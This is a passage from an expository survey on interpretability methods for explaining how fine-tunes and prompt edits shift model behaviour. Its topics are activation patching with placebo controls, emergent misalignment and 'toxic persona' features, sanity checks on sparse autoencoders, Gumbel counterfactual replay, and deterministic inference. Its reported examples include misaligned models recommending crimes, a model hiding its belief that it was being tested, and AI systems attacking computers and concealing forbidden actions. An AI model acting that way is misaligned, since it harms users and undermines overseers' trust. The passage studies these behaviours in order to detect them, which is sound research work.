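Some differences may be too complex for a short, complete explanation. Turning a base model into a chat model changes its replies in many ways, and Rao's theorem applies to that difference as it does to a whole model, so any summary much simpler than the difference will be wrong somewhere. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a base model and its chat version, and even with all its features it missed much of how the chat model's replies differ. After a broad fine-tune, an investigator can reasonably hope to explain particular changes one at a time, but shouldn't expect a short list that covers everything.

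## Whether a difference found inside the model is the cause

Even a single fine-tune alters many things inside a model, and most of them may have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. The most direct way to find out which ones matter is to restore some of the activations from before the fine-tune and see whether the old behaviour returns.

### Swapping activations between two versions

To patch activations between versions, researchers run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text. At one chosen place in the fine-tuned model, they replace its activations with the base model's, and the rest of the network computes its output from those. For a long reply, they run the base model on everything written so far and repeat the swap at every new token. Then they measure the behaviour they are studying, such as the percentage of unsafe answers.

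Call that percentage $B_{\text{pre}}$ in the base model, $B_{\text{post}}$ in the fine-tuned model and $B_{\text{patched}}$ in the fine-tuned model with the patch. The share of the shift that the patch undoes is

$$\text{share undone} = \frac{B_{\text{patched}} - B_{\text{post}}}{B_{\text{pre}} - B_{\text{post}}}$$

It is 1 if the patch brings the old behaviour all the way back and 0 if the patch changes nothing.

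Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are unsafe before a fine-tune and 80% are unsafe after it, and an investigator suspects one layer. Replacing what that layer adds to the running vector lowers the rate to 30%, so the share of the increase it reverses is (30 − 80)/(10 − 80), or about 0.71. The investigator then does the same to a control layer that nobody suspects, and the rate falls to 65%, a share of about 0.21.

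Patching the control layer also helps, because any patch gives the later layers a mixture of activations that didn't occur in training. The model may then ramble or contradict itself, and a grader will find little dangerous advice in a muddled answer. The control layer therefore serves as a placebo does in a drug trial, and only the gap between the two shares, about 0.5, is evidence that the suspected layer is the cause. This assumes that both patches disturb the model about equally, so a good control changes the activations by a similar amount.

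Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and see whether unsafe answers appear. Restoring old activations shows whether the new ones are necessary for the shift, while inserting new activations shows whether they are sufficient. The results can differ completely. Suppose the fine-tune changed two components, C and D, that work side by side in one layer, and the investigator patches only C:

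| | Unsafe answers after restoring the old C in the fine-tuned model | Unsafe answers after inserting the new C in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Either change alone is enough | 80% | 80% |
| The shift needs both changes | 10% | 10% |

If either change alone can cause the shift, someone who only restores the old C will see no effect and wrongly conclude that C is irrelevant. Someone who only inserts the new C will make the same mistake if the shift needs both changes.

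### Ten demands and a small experiment

In *Position: Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach* (February 2026), Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues want comparisons like these to become routine. They argue that standard explanation methods describe one model at a time, when the thing to explain is the difference between two. Their framework also covers prompt changes. In their example, a medical model recommends urgent care in 90% of emergencies, but in only 20% after a prompt tells it to reason step by step.

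They list ten demands for explanations of such shifts, which they offer as guiding principles. Four of them matter most here:

- **Matched conditions.** Investigators should give both versions the same prompts and measure them in the same way.
- **Robustness.** The explanation should survive paraphrased prompts and repeated runs.
- **Placebo controls.** Investigators should check that the explanation is specific to this change, for instance by patching components they don't suspect.
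- **Causal tests.** Patching old activations into the new model should suppress the behaviour, and patching new activations into the old model should induce it.

They also ask investigators to say which of their claims rest on correlation and which on intervention.

Their own experiment uses an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice made it play down symptoms and discourage people from seeking timely care. They compared the original and fine-tuned models on 15 requests for medical advice. In one example, Integrated Gradients, whose limits Bilodeau and colleagues proved, gave words such as "mild" and "headache" more weight in the fine-tuned model. The two models' activations were similar in the early layers and diverged in the last three, most of all in the third-to-last.

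The researchers then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at the output of the third-to-last layer with the base model's, and its replies became closer in meaning to the base model's. They also trained a classifier to tell the two models' replies apart by their activations at that layer, and steered the fine-tuned model away from the direction the classifier had learned. In the example they show, clearly unsafe advice became more reasonable.

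The experiment does well on its own demand for matched conditions and less well on its other demands. Fifteen prompts are very few. If the team had counted unsafe answers, one per prompt, even a gap between 30% and 65% would have been only borderline evidence. They patched in one direction and mention the reverse as a possible further check. They measured the patch's effect by text similarity, but a reply can sound much like the base model's and still tell someone with chest pain to wait. A better measure, which appears in their own example, would have been the percentage of emergencies in which the model recommends urgent care.

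Ciaperoni and colleagues also report no control layer. This matters more than usual because they replaced the whole running vector, not just what one layer had added to it, so the last two layers worked from the base model's results. A patch at almost any late layer would have pulled the replies towards the base model's, and a patch one layer later would probably have pulled them further. The experiment suggests that some of the shift arises before the last two layers, but it doesn't single out the third-to-last. They present the experiment as an illustration of their framework, and it is reasonable for that purpose.

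### Emergent misalignment

Work on emergent misalignment provides the best evidence that researchers can strengthen or weaken a fine-tune's effect by intervening inside the model. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that such a model begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Betley's team judged 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code can't be the whole cause.

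A team at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), looked for the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects has the same effect. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Then they searched for the cause in four steps:

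1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and selected 1,000 features whose average activation had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the 10 that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
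4. They read the texts that activated those 10 most strongly.

The most powerful feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) that told the model to play a character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding its vector made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The subtraction result is more convincing because the team had picked the features for their effects when added.

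How much this feature rose also separated every misaligned model the team examined from every aligned one. The feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the team's tests found no misalignment at that level. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, because doing so makes the training examples more probable. The same character would also recommend robbing banks, which explains why training on bad advice about cars could change answers on unrelated subjects. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly reweights what a model could already do.

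The toxic persona feature doesn't explain everything about the fine-tuned models. Each model had its own mixture of misbehaviours, which no single feature reproduced. For instance, the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't reduce its accuracy, while one of the sarcasm features did reduce it. Wang and colleagues also admit that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, a language model could grade it, and the fine-tune was short.

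Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, don't need a dictionary of features. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers derive a vector automatically from a plain description of a character trait. The vector is the average activation when the model shows the trait minus the average when it doesn't. Steering with the vector strengthens the trait, and steering against it could correct an unwanted trait introduced by a fine-tune. Researchers can also monitor how far a model's activations point along the vector. Because the vector comes from a description of the trait and not from the fine-tune, an investigator still has to show that the fine-tune moved the model in that direction.

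### The persona result with controls

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature experiment on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They improved the comparison by pairing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, which removes differences that any training on medicine or law would cause. The bad-advice models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while the good-advice models did so at most 0.4% of the time.

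Most of the 200 features that had risen furthest had no obvious connection with misalignment, and many responded to things like the structure of a conversation. The researchers therefore read the features' labels and picked about 30 candidates per model that related to themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Only a fifth of the candidates made an aligned model misaligned, and the size of a feature's rise didn't predict how well it caused misalignment, so blaming the largest internal difference would often have been wrong.

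As a control, the team steered with 50 random features from the same top 200. For each feature, they measured the highest rate of misalignment it could produce without too many incoherent answers. In Gemma 2, this rate averaged 4.63% for the chosen features and 0.06% for the random ones. The averages were 2.22% and 0.06% in Llama, and 3.28% and 0.20% in Qwen. The researchers tried extra steering strengths on promising features, which may have widened the gap a little, but it's hard to see how that could explain all of it.

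Steering with one feature in the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, although fine-tuning had never produced more than 35%. This gap exposes a weakness of steering as evidence about causes. The researchers choose the strength that has the greatest effect, so the result shows what a direction can do to the model at that strength, but not how far the fine-tune moved the model in that direction. Patching avoids this problem because it uses activations at their natural strength, as in the projection test for the Activation Difference Lens.

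How strongly a feature induced misalignment was also a poor guide to how well it could remove it. The features that induced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not remove misalignment from the fine-tuned models across all three fields. Another Gemma 2 feature, which the team labelled "Megalomaniacal Declarations", reduced the misalignment rate to about 1% in every field. Evidently, a feature can be able to cause a behaviour without being what caused it in a particular model.

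Nadaf, an independent researcher, did the most to separate these possibilities, working with one Qwen model of 14 billion parameters. Nadaf ran the same reply through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing them as careful. Since the words of the reply were identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description. Such differences in four unrelated fields shared a small set of directions, a persona subspace, which Nadaf fixed before testing it on any misaligned model. In every test, a random subspace or vector served as the control:

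| Intervention | Measure | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing it throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers (27.7% without the intervention) | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removing it from the finished fine-tuned model as it writes | Share of the misalignment undone | 36% | −1.6% |
| Adding it to the original model | Misaligned answers | up to 45.4% | 0% |

Removal during fine-tuning kept the model from learning even the bad advice in its training data, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. The apparently complete prevention may therefore have come from blocking all of the learning, in which case we can infer little from it about how the learning spreads.

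For somebody investigating a finished model, the 36% is more useful. It is the share undone, as defined by the formula above, and its confidence interval runs from about 17% to 52%. The control's share is close to zero, so these directions carry roughly a third of the effect once training is over. The rest may depend on other mechanisms, or this way of removing the subspace may be too weak. Nadaf's measurements don't distinguish between these possibilities. The control is also limited, because it had as many dimensions as the persona subspace but wasn't matched for how heavily the model uses them.

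### Different explanations that pass the same test

Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning had also weakened some features, including ones for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening these again reduced misalignment about as well as weakening the bad personas did. An investigator could therefore cite a successful experiment whether they attributed the misalignment to stronger bad personas or to a weaker assistant identity.

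Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation of a given kind. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking whether either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" holds.

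Researchers usually try to identify the method a network uses in one of two ways. Some look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its components. Others guess the algorithm first and then look for where it fits in the network. They change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the network's activations, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output.

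Méloux and colleagues tried starting from the circuit and starting from the algorithm on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found many different circuits that reproduced XOR without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed the causal test perfectly in several different parts of the network. If a network this small has so many explanations that pass, a perfect score on such a test can't establish that an explanation of a large model is the only one.

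The same group's later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), attributes much of this to overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Components C and D were an invented example, but in real networks, other components sometimes compensate when researchers disable one, so disabling a component that normally produces the behaviour may have no visible effect. Something similar may have happened in Nadaf's experiment. When Nadaf prevented certain weight matrices from changing along the persona directions during fine-tuning, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

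### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance, so it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions.

The paper describes a similar exercise with BERT, an older language model, after its weights were replaced with random numbers. A simple classifier could still use the activations to predict, with some success, whether a sentence from a film review was positive. A random network passes on some information about the words it receives, so finding that information in the activations doesn't show that the network has learned to use it.

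Feature dictionaries have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the features often scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. High scores therefore don't prove that a dictionary has found anything the network learned.

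In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They fixed either the features' directions or their patterns of activation at random values and compared the results with fully trained dictionaries. The random versions scored nearly as well as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They scored about the same on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which tests whether changing features changes the output as intended. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

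A readable label such as "toxic persona" is therefore weak evidence by itself. The steering results are stronger evidence, because random features and random directions had almost no effect in the same experiments. But Vetter and colleagues took their random features from an ordinary trained dictionary. A tougher control would be to choose persona-like features by their labels from a partly random dictionary and test whether they steer the model just as well.

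### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest one reply, which is to stop expecting a single correct explanation and ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), giving up ambitious reverse engineering for more practical problems. The team wrote in a companion post, "We do not need near-complete understanding to have significant impact."

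This works quite well for late changes. If a patch undoes half of a shift and a matched control undoes none of it, that remains true even if another patch would do the same. The finding becomes misleading when someone presents the patched mechanism as the only one. An engineer who just wants the old behaviour back may not care whether the fine-tune strengthened a villain persona or weakened the assistant persona. But someone who needs to know where the model will misbehave next should look for prompts on which the two explanations imply different answers.

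The XOR result may also exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four inputs, so researchers have very few chances to rule out an explanation. A language model accepts an enormous number of inputs, and each is a potential test. But it also contains far more places where a wrong explanation could fit by chance.

Researchers can avoid feature dictionaries by studying neurons directly. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable, so there is no need to train a second model to untangle the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied this idea to fine-tuning in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, using model organisms that included emergent misalignment. They conclude that fine-tuning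 reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining, and that studying neurons helps auditors find hidden behaviours. Their method avoids artefacts of a trained dictionary, but an investigator still has to intervene on a neuron to learn whether it caused the shift.

Researchers can also make good controls much more easily for a language model than for a brain. They can randomise all of the model's weights or just one block, or run the same analysis on a half-trained version. To study a fine-tune, they can train a second copy on harmless data from the same field, as Vetter and colleagues did, or compare the model with an identical copy of itself, as Kassem and colleagues did for their crosscoder.

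### Anthropic's revised priorities

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool that translates a language model's activations into ordinary language (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

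That training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their main examples by other means, such as varying the prompt. They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who also led the 2024 crosscoder paper, explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

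One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so relying on what they write is riskier. He thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. He says such investigations "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted", or on what in its context drove the decision, and he considers these natural questions for interpretability.

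## What a sampled output would have been under another prompt

Someone investigating what drove a model's decision often has only one transcript. They may want to know what the model would have written on that occasion if one line of the prompt had been different. Under greedy decoding, they can change the line and run the model again to find out. If the decoder samples, it's less clear that the new output is what the model *would* have written.

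Suppose the late change in the A and B example is a prompt edit that raises B's probability from 0.4 to 0.7, and the model wrote A under the old prompt. Would it have written B under the new one? Some researchers think the answer depends on the random draw that produced the A, and they have worked out how to reuse that draw. Others think we can say only that B would have had a probability of 0.7.

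### Replaying the random draw

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first view with an invented exchange. A user asks a model for its favourite colour, and it answers that it likes blue, the colour of the sea. Someone then changes "blue" to "purple" and has the model continue from there. With new random numbers, the continuation might thank the user for asking, but with the original ones it describes purple as the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the original reply.

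The method treats the decoder as a structural causal model, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable in such a model is a fixed function of its causes and some outside noise, so anyone who knows the noise can change a cause and recalculate the result. To put sampling into this form, the researchers use a procedure called the Gumbel-max trick:

1. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, draw a random number $r_v$ between 0 and 1 and convert it into noise, $u_v = -\ln(-\ln r_v)$. These values follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution and mostly lie between about −1 and 3.
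2. Add each token's noise to its logit. The logarithm of its probability works equally well.
3. Write the token with the largest total.

Over many draws, each token is chosen in proportion to its softmax probability. To replay a draw under a new prompt, one runs the model on that prompt, adds the noise from the original draw to the new logits, and picks the token with the highest total. Chatzi's team records the random number generator's state at each token so that the noise can be recreated later.

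Most transcripts don't include a record of the noise used in sampling. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) infer noise that could have produced the text. They can't recover the true values, because many different values would have led to the same token, but they can sample from the distribution of the noise given the text. At each position, they first draw a total of logit plus noise for the token that was chosen, then draw lower totals for the other tokens, using the distribution conditioned on their being lower. They then subtract the logits to get the noise.

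Suppose the model wrote A under the old prompt, where the log probabilities were −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B. Each option's total is its log probability plus random noise, and the model writes the option with the higher total. Suppose we draw totals consistent with the model having written A, and get 0.39 for A and −0.42 for B. The noise was then 0.90 for A and 0.50 for B. Under the new prompt, the log probabilities are −1.20 and −0.36, so the same noise gives totals of −0.30 for A and 0.14 for B, and the model would have written B. But if we had drawn a total of 0.99 for A and the same total for B, A's noise would have been 1.50 and its new total 0.30, so the model would still have written A.

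With only two tokens, only the difference in noise, $D = u_B - u_A$, matters. The model writes A under the old prompt when $D$ is below $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, which happens with probability 0.6. It writes A under the new prompt when $D$ is below $\ln(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$, which happens with probability 0.3. Every draw that gives A under the new prompt therefore also gives A under the old one. So if the model wrote B under the old prompt, the replay always keeps B, but if it wrote A, the replay keeps A with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

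This is an example of counterfactual stability, the main reason researchers like the method. A different token can replace the observed one only if its probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the observed token's. Here B's probability rose by a factor of 1.75 while A's halved, so an A can turn into a B but not the reverse.

### What replay shows in practice

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a short story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a magical island and ends up with nothing. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new sampling noise, the story diverged after a few words, but when they reused the old noise, it followed the original for two sentences and then ended happily for Maeve. They also tried deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship, and with the old noise the story stayed the same until its last few words.

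They also tested this on 2,000 real user prompts, changing a random token in the reply and regenerating what came after it. The replayed text was closer to the original than new samples were, for both models and every temperature they tested.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt, so their experiments are directly relevant to fine-tuning. They had base models continue sentences from Wikipedia, inferred the sampling noise behind each continuation, and replayed it through changed versions of the models. An Egyptian athlete was a weightlifter in base Llama 3's continuation and a squash player in the instruction-tuned version's, generated with the same noise. An edit meant only to make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris also altered unrelated sentences, typically by an edit distance of 10% to 15%.

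An unchanged copy of the model would have reproduced every sentence exactly, so any difference comes from the change to the model, whereas new samples could differ even without one. But the distances don't show how many of the model's probabilities changed substantially, because one early difference can alter the rest of a sentence.

They also took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris and replayed them through the edited model. About 55% of the replayed sentences mentioned Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. The 45% doesn't measure how often the edited model says Paris, because the team had selected sentences whose noise had already led to "Paris", and replaying a sentence makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote before.

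### The answer depends on the sampler

The Gumbel-max trick is only one way to draw from a given set of probabilities. Another is to lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, starting with the most probable, and choose a point on the line with one random number. Under the old prompt, A covers 0 to 0.6 and B covers the rest. Under the new prompt, B is more probable, so it comes first and covers 0 to 0.7.

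If this decoder wrote A under the old prompt, its number was below 0.6, and the same number would now always give B. If it wrote B, the number was between 0.6 and 1, and only a quarter of that range still gives B. Compare this with the Gumbel method and with simply running the new prompt again:

| Method | If A was observed, chance of A | If B was observed, chance of B | Chance of B overall |
|---|---|---|---|
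| New run | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Replayed Gumbel noise | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Replayed number, most probable token first | 0 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

The overall probability of B weights each case by how often it occurs. With the Gumbel method, A occurs 60% of the time and turns into B half the time, while B occurs 40% of the time and always stays B, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. All three methods give the same shift in the probability of B, from 0.4 to 0.7. They differ only in their results for a single sampled output, where the two replay methods are as far apart as the probabilities allow.

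Both teams know about this problem. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that sampling along a line depends on an arbitrary ordering of the tokens. They also prove that, with more than two tokens, a decoder that adds independent noise from one distribution to every logit and picks the largest total gives the softmax probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel. That makes Gumbel noise a natural choice but doesn't show that any particular model's decoder works this way.

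### Running the new prompt again

Sander Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), argues that investigators can simply run the new prompt. He calls this the simple semantics of counterfactuals:

$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y = y,\, X = x,\, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*)$$

The left side is the probability that the model would have written $y^*$ in response to the prompt $x^*$, given that it actually wrote $y$ in response to $x$. The right side is the ordinary probability of $y^*$ under the new prompt, so what the model wrote in response to $x$ makes no difference.

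He derives this from a causal model without hidden noise, in which a variable's causes determine the probabilities of its values. In such a model, we learn from an observation only what a mechanism did under the causes that were present. Every token of a reply depends on the whole prompt, so changing any part of the prompt would change the causes of every token. The actual reply therefore gives no information about what the model would have written under a different prompt.

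Beckers uses "the literal interpretation" of a language model to mean an account that includes the program generating the computer's pseudo-random numbers. He thinks this interpretation answers the wrong question. If a decoder takes its seed, the number that starts the random number generator, from the clock, then on the literal interpretation the most likely output under a different prompt could depend on whether the run was on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. He prefers to treat the draw as truly random, as computer scientists usually do when they interpret programs that use random numbers.

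In his view, the Gumbel method follows neither interpretation consistently. It describes the sampler as deterministic, as the literal interpretation does, but replaces the model's real sampler with a more convenient one and assumes the model is still the same.

He also objects that the method assumes more than counterfactual stability. In one of his examples, three outputs have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model produces the second. Under a different prompt, the probabilities would be 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The first and third outputs were equally likely under the original prompt, so observing the second seems to give no reason to adjust their new probabilities. Yet the Gumbel method changes them to 0.35 and 0.65.

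He argues that stability is itself a bias. If 1,000 outputs are equally likely under both prompts, stability requires that the model would certainly have produced the same output under the other prompt, while a new run would match it only one time in 1,000. This bias makes every prompt edit look less effective, so it is harder to find a small edit that would have changed the output.

The example with 1,000 outputs can also support the other side. If an edit changes no probabilities, it's natural to say that it made no difference and that the output would have been the same. People reason this way about coins. Someone who turned down a bet on heads and then saw heads come up will say they would have won. Beckers's framework gives the same answer for the coin, because the bet isn't a cause of how it lands. But the framework treats every word of a prompt as a cause of every token in the reply,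 even a word that changes no probabilities.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a different problem with replaying tokens. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have meant facing the lion. Replay therefore makes the model more likely to face the lion because it hid from the bear. They propose carrying over the meaning of the choice, here caution, instead of the token.

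They also set a useful requirement for any such method. Averaged over everything the model might have written, its answers should match the probabilities of a new run. All three methods in the table pass. Beckers suggests keeping stability without Gumbel noise by running the new prompt and discarding outputs that stability rules out, but this can fail the requirement. In the A and B example, it gives B a probability of 1 if B was observed and 0.7 if A was observed. The average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82, although the new prompt gives B only 0.7. He offers this as a deliberate bias for particular purposes, but it is unsuitable for measuring how far an edit moved the model.

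### When shared noise is useful

Beckers accepts that the Gumbel method has practical uses. The main one is reducing the number of samples needed to compare models, which *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) does by running several models with the same noise.

In the A and B example, sharing noise between paired runs helps a tester who can only see outputs estimate how much an edit raised B's probability. With separate noise, the output changes from A to B with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and from B to A with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. With shared noise, it changes from A to B with probability 0.3 and never from B to A. The average change is 0.3 in both cases, but shared noise reduces the variance per pair from 0.45 to 0.21, so the tester needs fewer than half as many runs for the same precision.

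Chatzi and colleagues used shared noise in this way to look for bias. Llama 3 wrote census records for fictional people, and the median income was the same for men and women. When the team changed a person's sex and reused the same noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The team could have found the same average effect from enough runs with new noise, but that would have taken more computation.

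Other people want the bias towards similarity. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) infers the noise behind a piece of student writing, then replays that noise with a different target score in the prompt to get a version that resembles the original but would earn a different score.

New runs seem the better default for investigating a late change. They need no access to the decoder, so they work with commercial models, and they directly measure what the change did to the probabilities. They are less practical for long replies, where almost every output is unique, unless the tester counts something simpler, such as how often the model refuses. Beckers discusses only changes to the prompt and leaves changed weights for later work. His argument probably extends to a fine-tune, since every token depends on the weights too.

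### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle it

Both sides agree that running the new prompt shows what a deterministic model would have output. A temperature of 0 makes a model deterministic "at least approximately", as Beckers notes, but the approximation can be poor on real servers.

Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds $0.1$ to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets $0$, because rounding removes the $0.1$. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adds $0.1$, it gets $0.1$. A language model sums a huge number of products to compute its logits, and adding them in a different order can change the logits' last digits.

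Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the order of addition varies with batch size. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The rounding in one user's reply therefore depends on how busy the service is at that moment. Many people instead blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable sequence, but running the same set of requests twice generally gives identical results.

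A tiny change in the logits usually has no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can make greedy decoding pick the other one, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

The lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the replies gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

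These variations can change answers as well as wording. In *Detent* (November 2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues ran two models on 1,319 school maths problems under three levels of load, using greedy decoding. With ordinary server settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B's wording changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. For Llama 3.1 70B, the counts were 484 and 16. Load hardly changed overall accuracy, but it made individual answers less reliable as evidence. Someone who found that 30 of Qwen's answers had changed after a prompt edit might be seeing only the effect of a difference in traffic.

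Caching can also change outputs, even when batch size is fixed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests in which requests ran one at a time, so other users' traffic couldn't affect them. Outputs could still change when the server reused stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same opening, because reuse changes how much of the text the server processes at once. *Vosti* (2026) argues that the whole serving system therefore has to be deterministic, including the scheduler and the cache.

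### The cost of deterministic serving

Deterministic inference used to be much slower than ordinary inference. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with ordinary settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. One user's request for determinism can also slow down everyone else in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in a server's throughput in such a case.

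Newer systems have greatly reduced the slowdown from deterministic serving. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a standard size so that ordinary kernels behave consistently. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that servers lose determinism by switching between kernels as the batch changes. Their system fixes the choice of kernel in advance for each kind of workload. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs. Its speed depends on traffic resembling what the operator tuned it for.

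### What a recorded seed can explain

An operator can reproduce a sampled reply by fixing the seed and serving the model deterministically, since rounding can otherwise vary even with the same seed. Xin and colleagues had three models each write 512 maths solutions at temperature 1, and reproduced every one exactly while the other requests in the batch changed. An operator who keeps the seed, the full prompt, the weights and the server settings can recreate a puzzling reply and study the activations that produced it.

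They can also change one line of the prompt and keep the same random numbers. On some servers this is literally a Gumbel replay. LMSYS explains that SGLang's deterministic mode samples by adding seeded Gumbel noise to the logits, so Beckers's complaint about replacing the real sampler doesn't apply there. There is a definite answer to what the server would have written with the same seed and another prompt, and anyone with the same setup can check it. But the noise has to stay matched to the same positions in the reply, and Chatzi and colleagues warn that reusing a seed may not achieve this when the new input has a different number of tokens.

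Xin's system reproduces outputs exactly only for one model on one deployment with fixed settings, so the same seed may give a different reply on other hardware. The seed also can't control what an agent's tools return. Hydari and Iqbal point out that it can't stop a web page from changing or a request to another service from timing out. Investigators would have to record the tools' responses and feed them back in during the replay.

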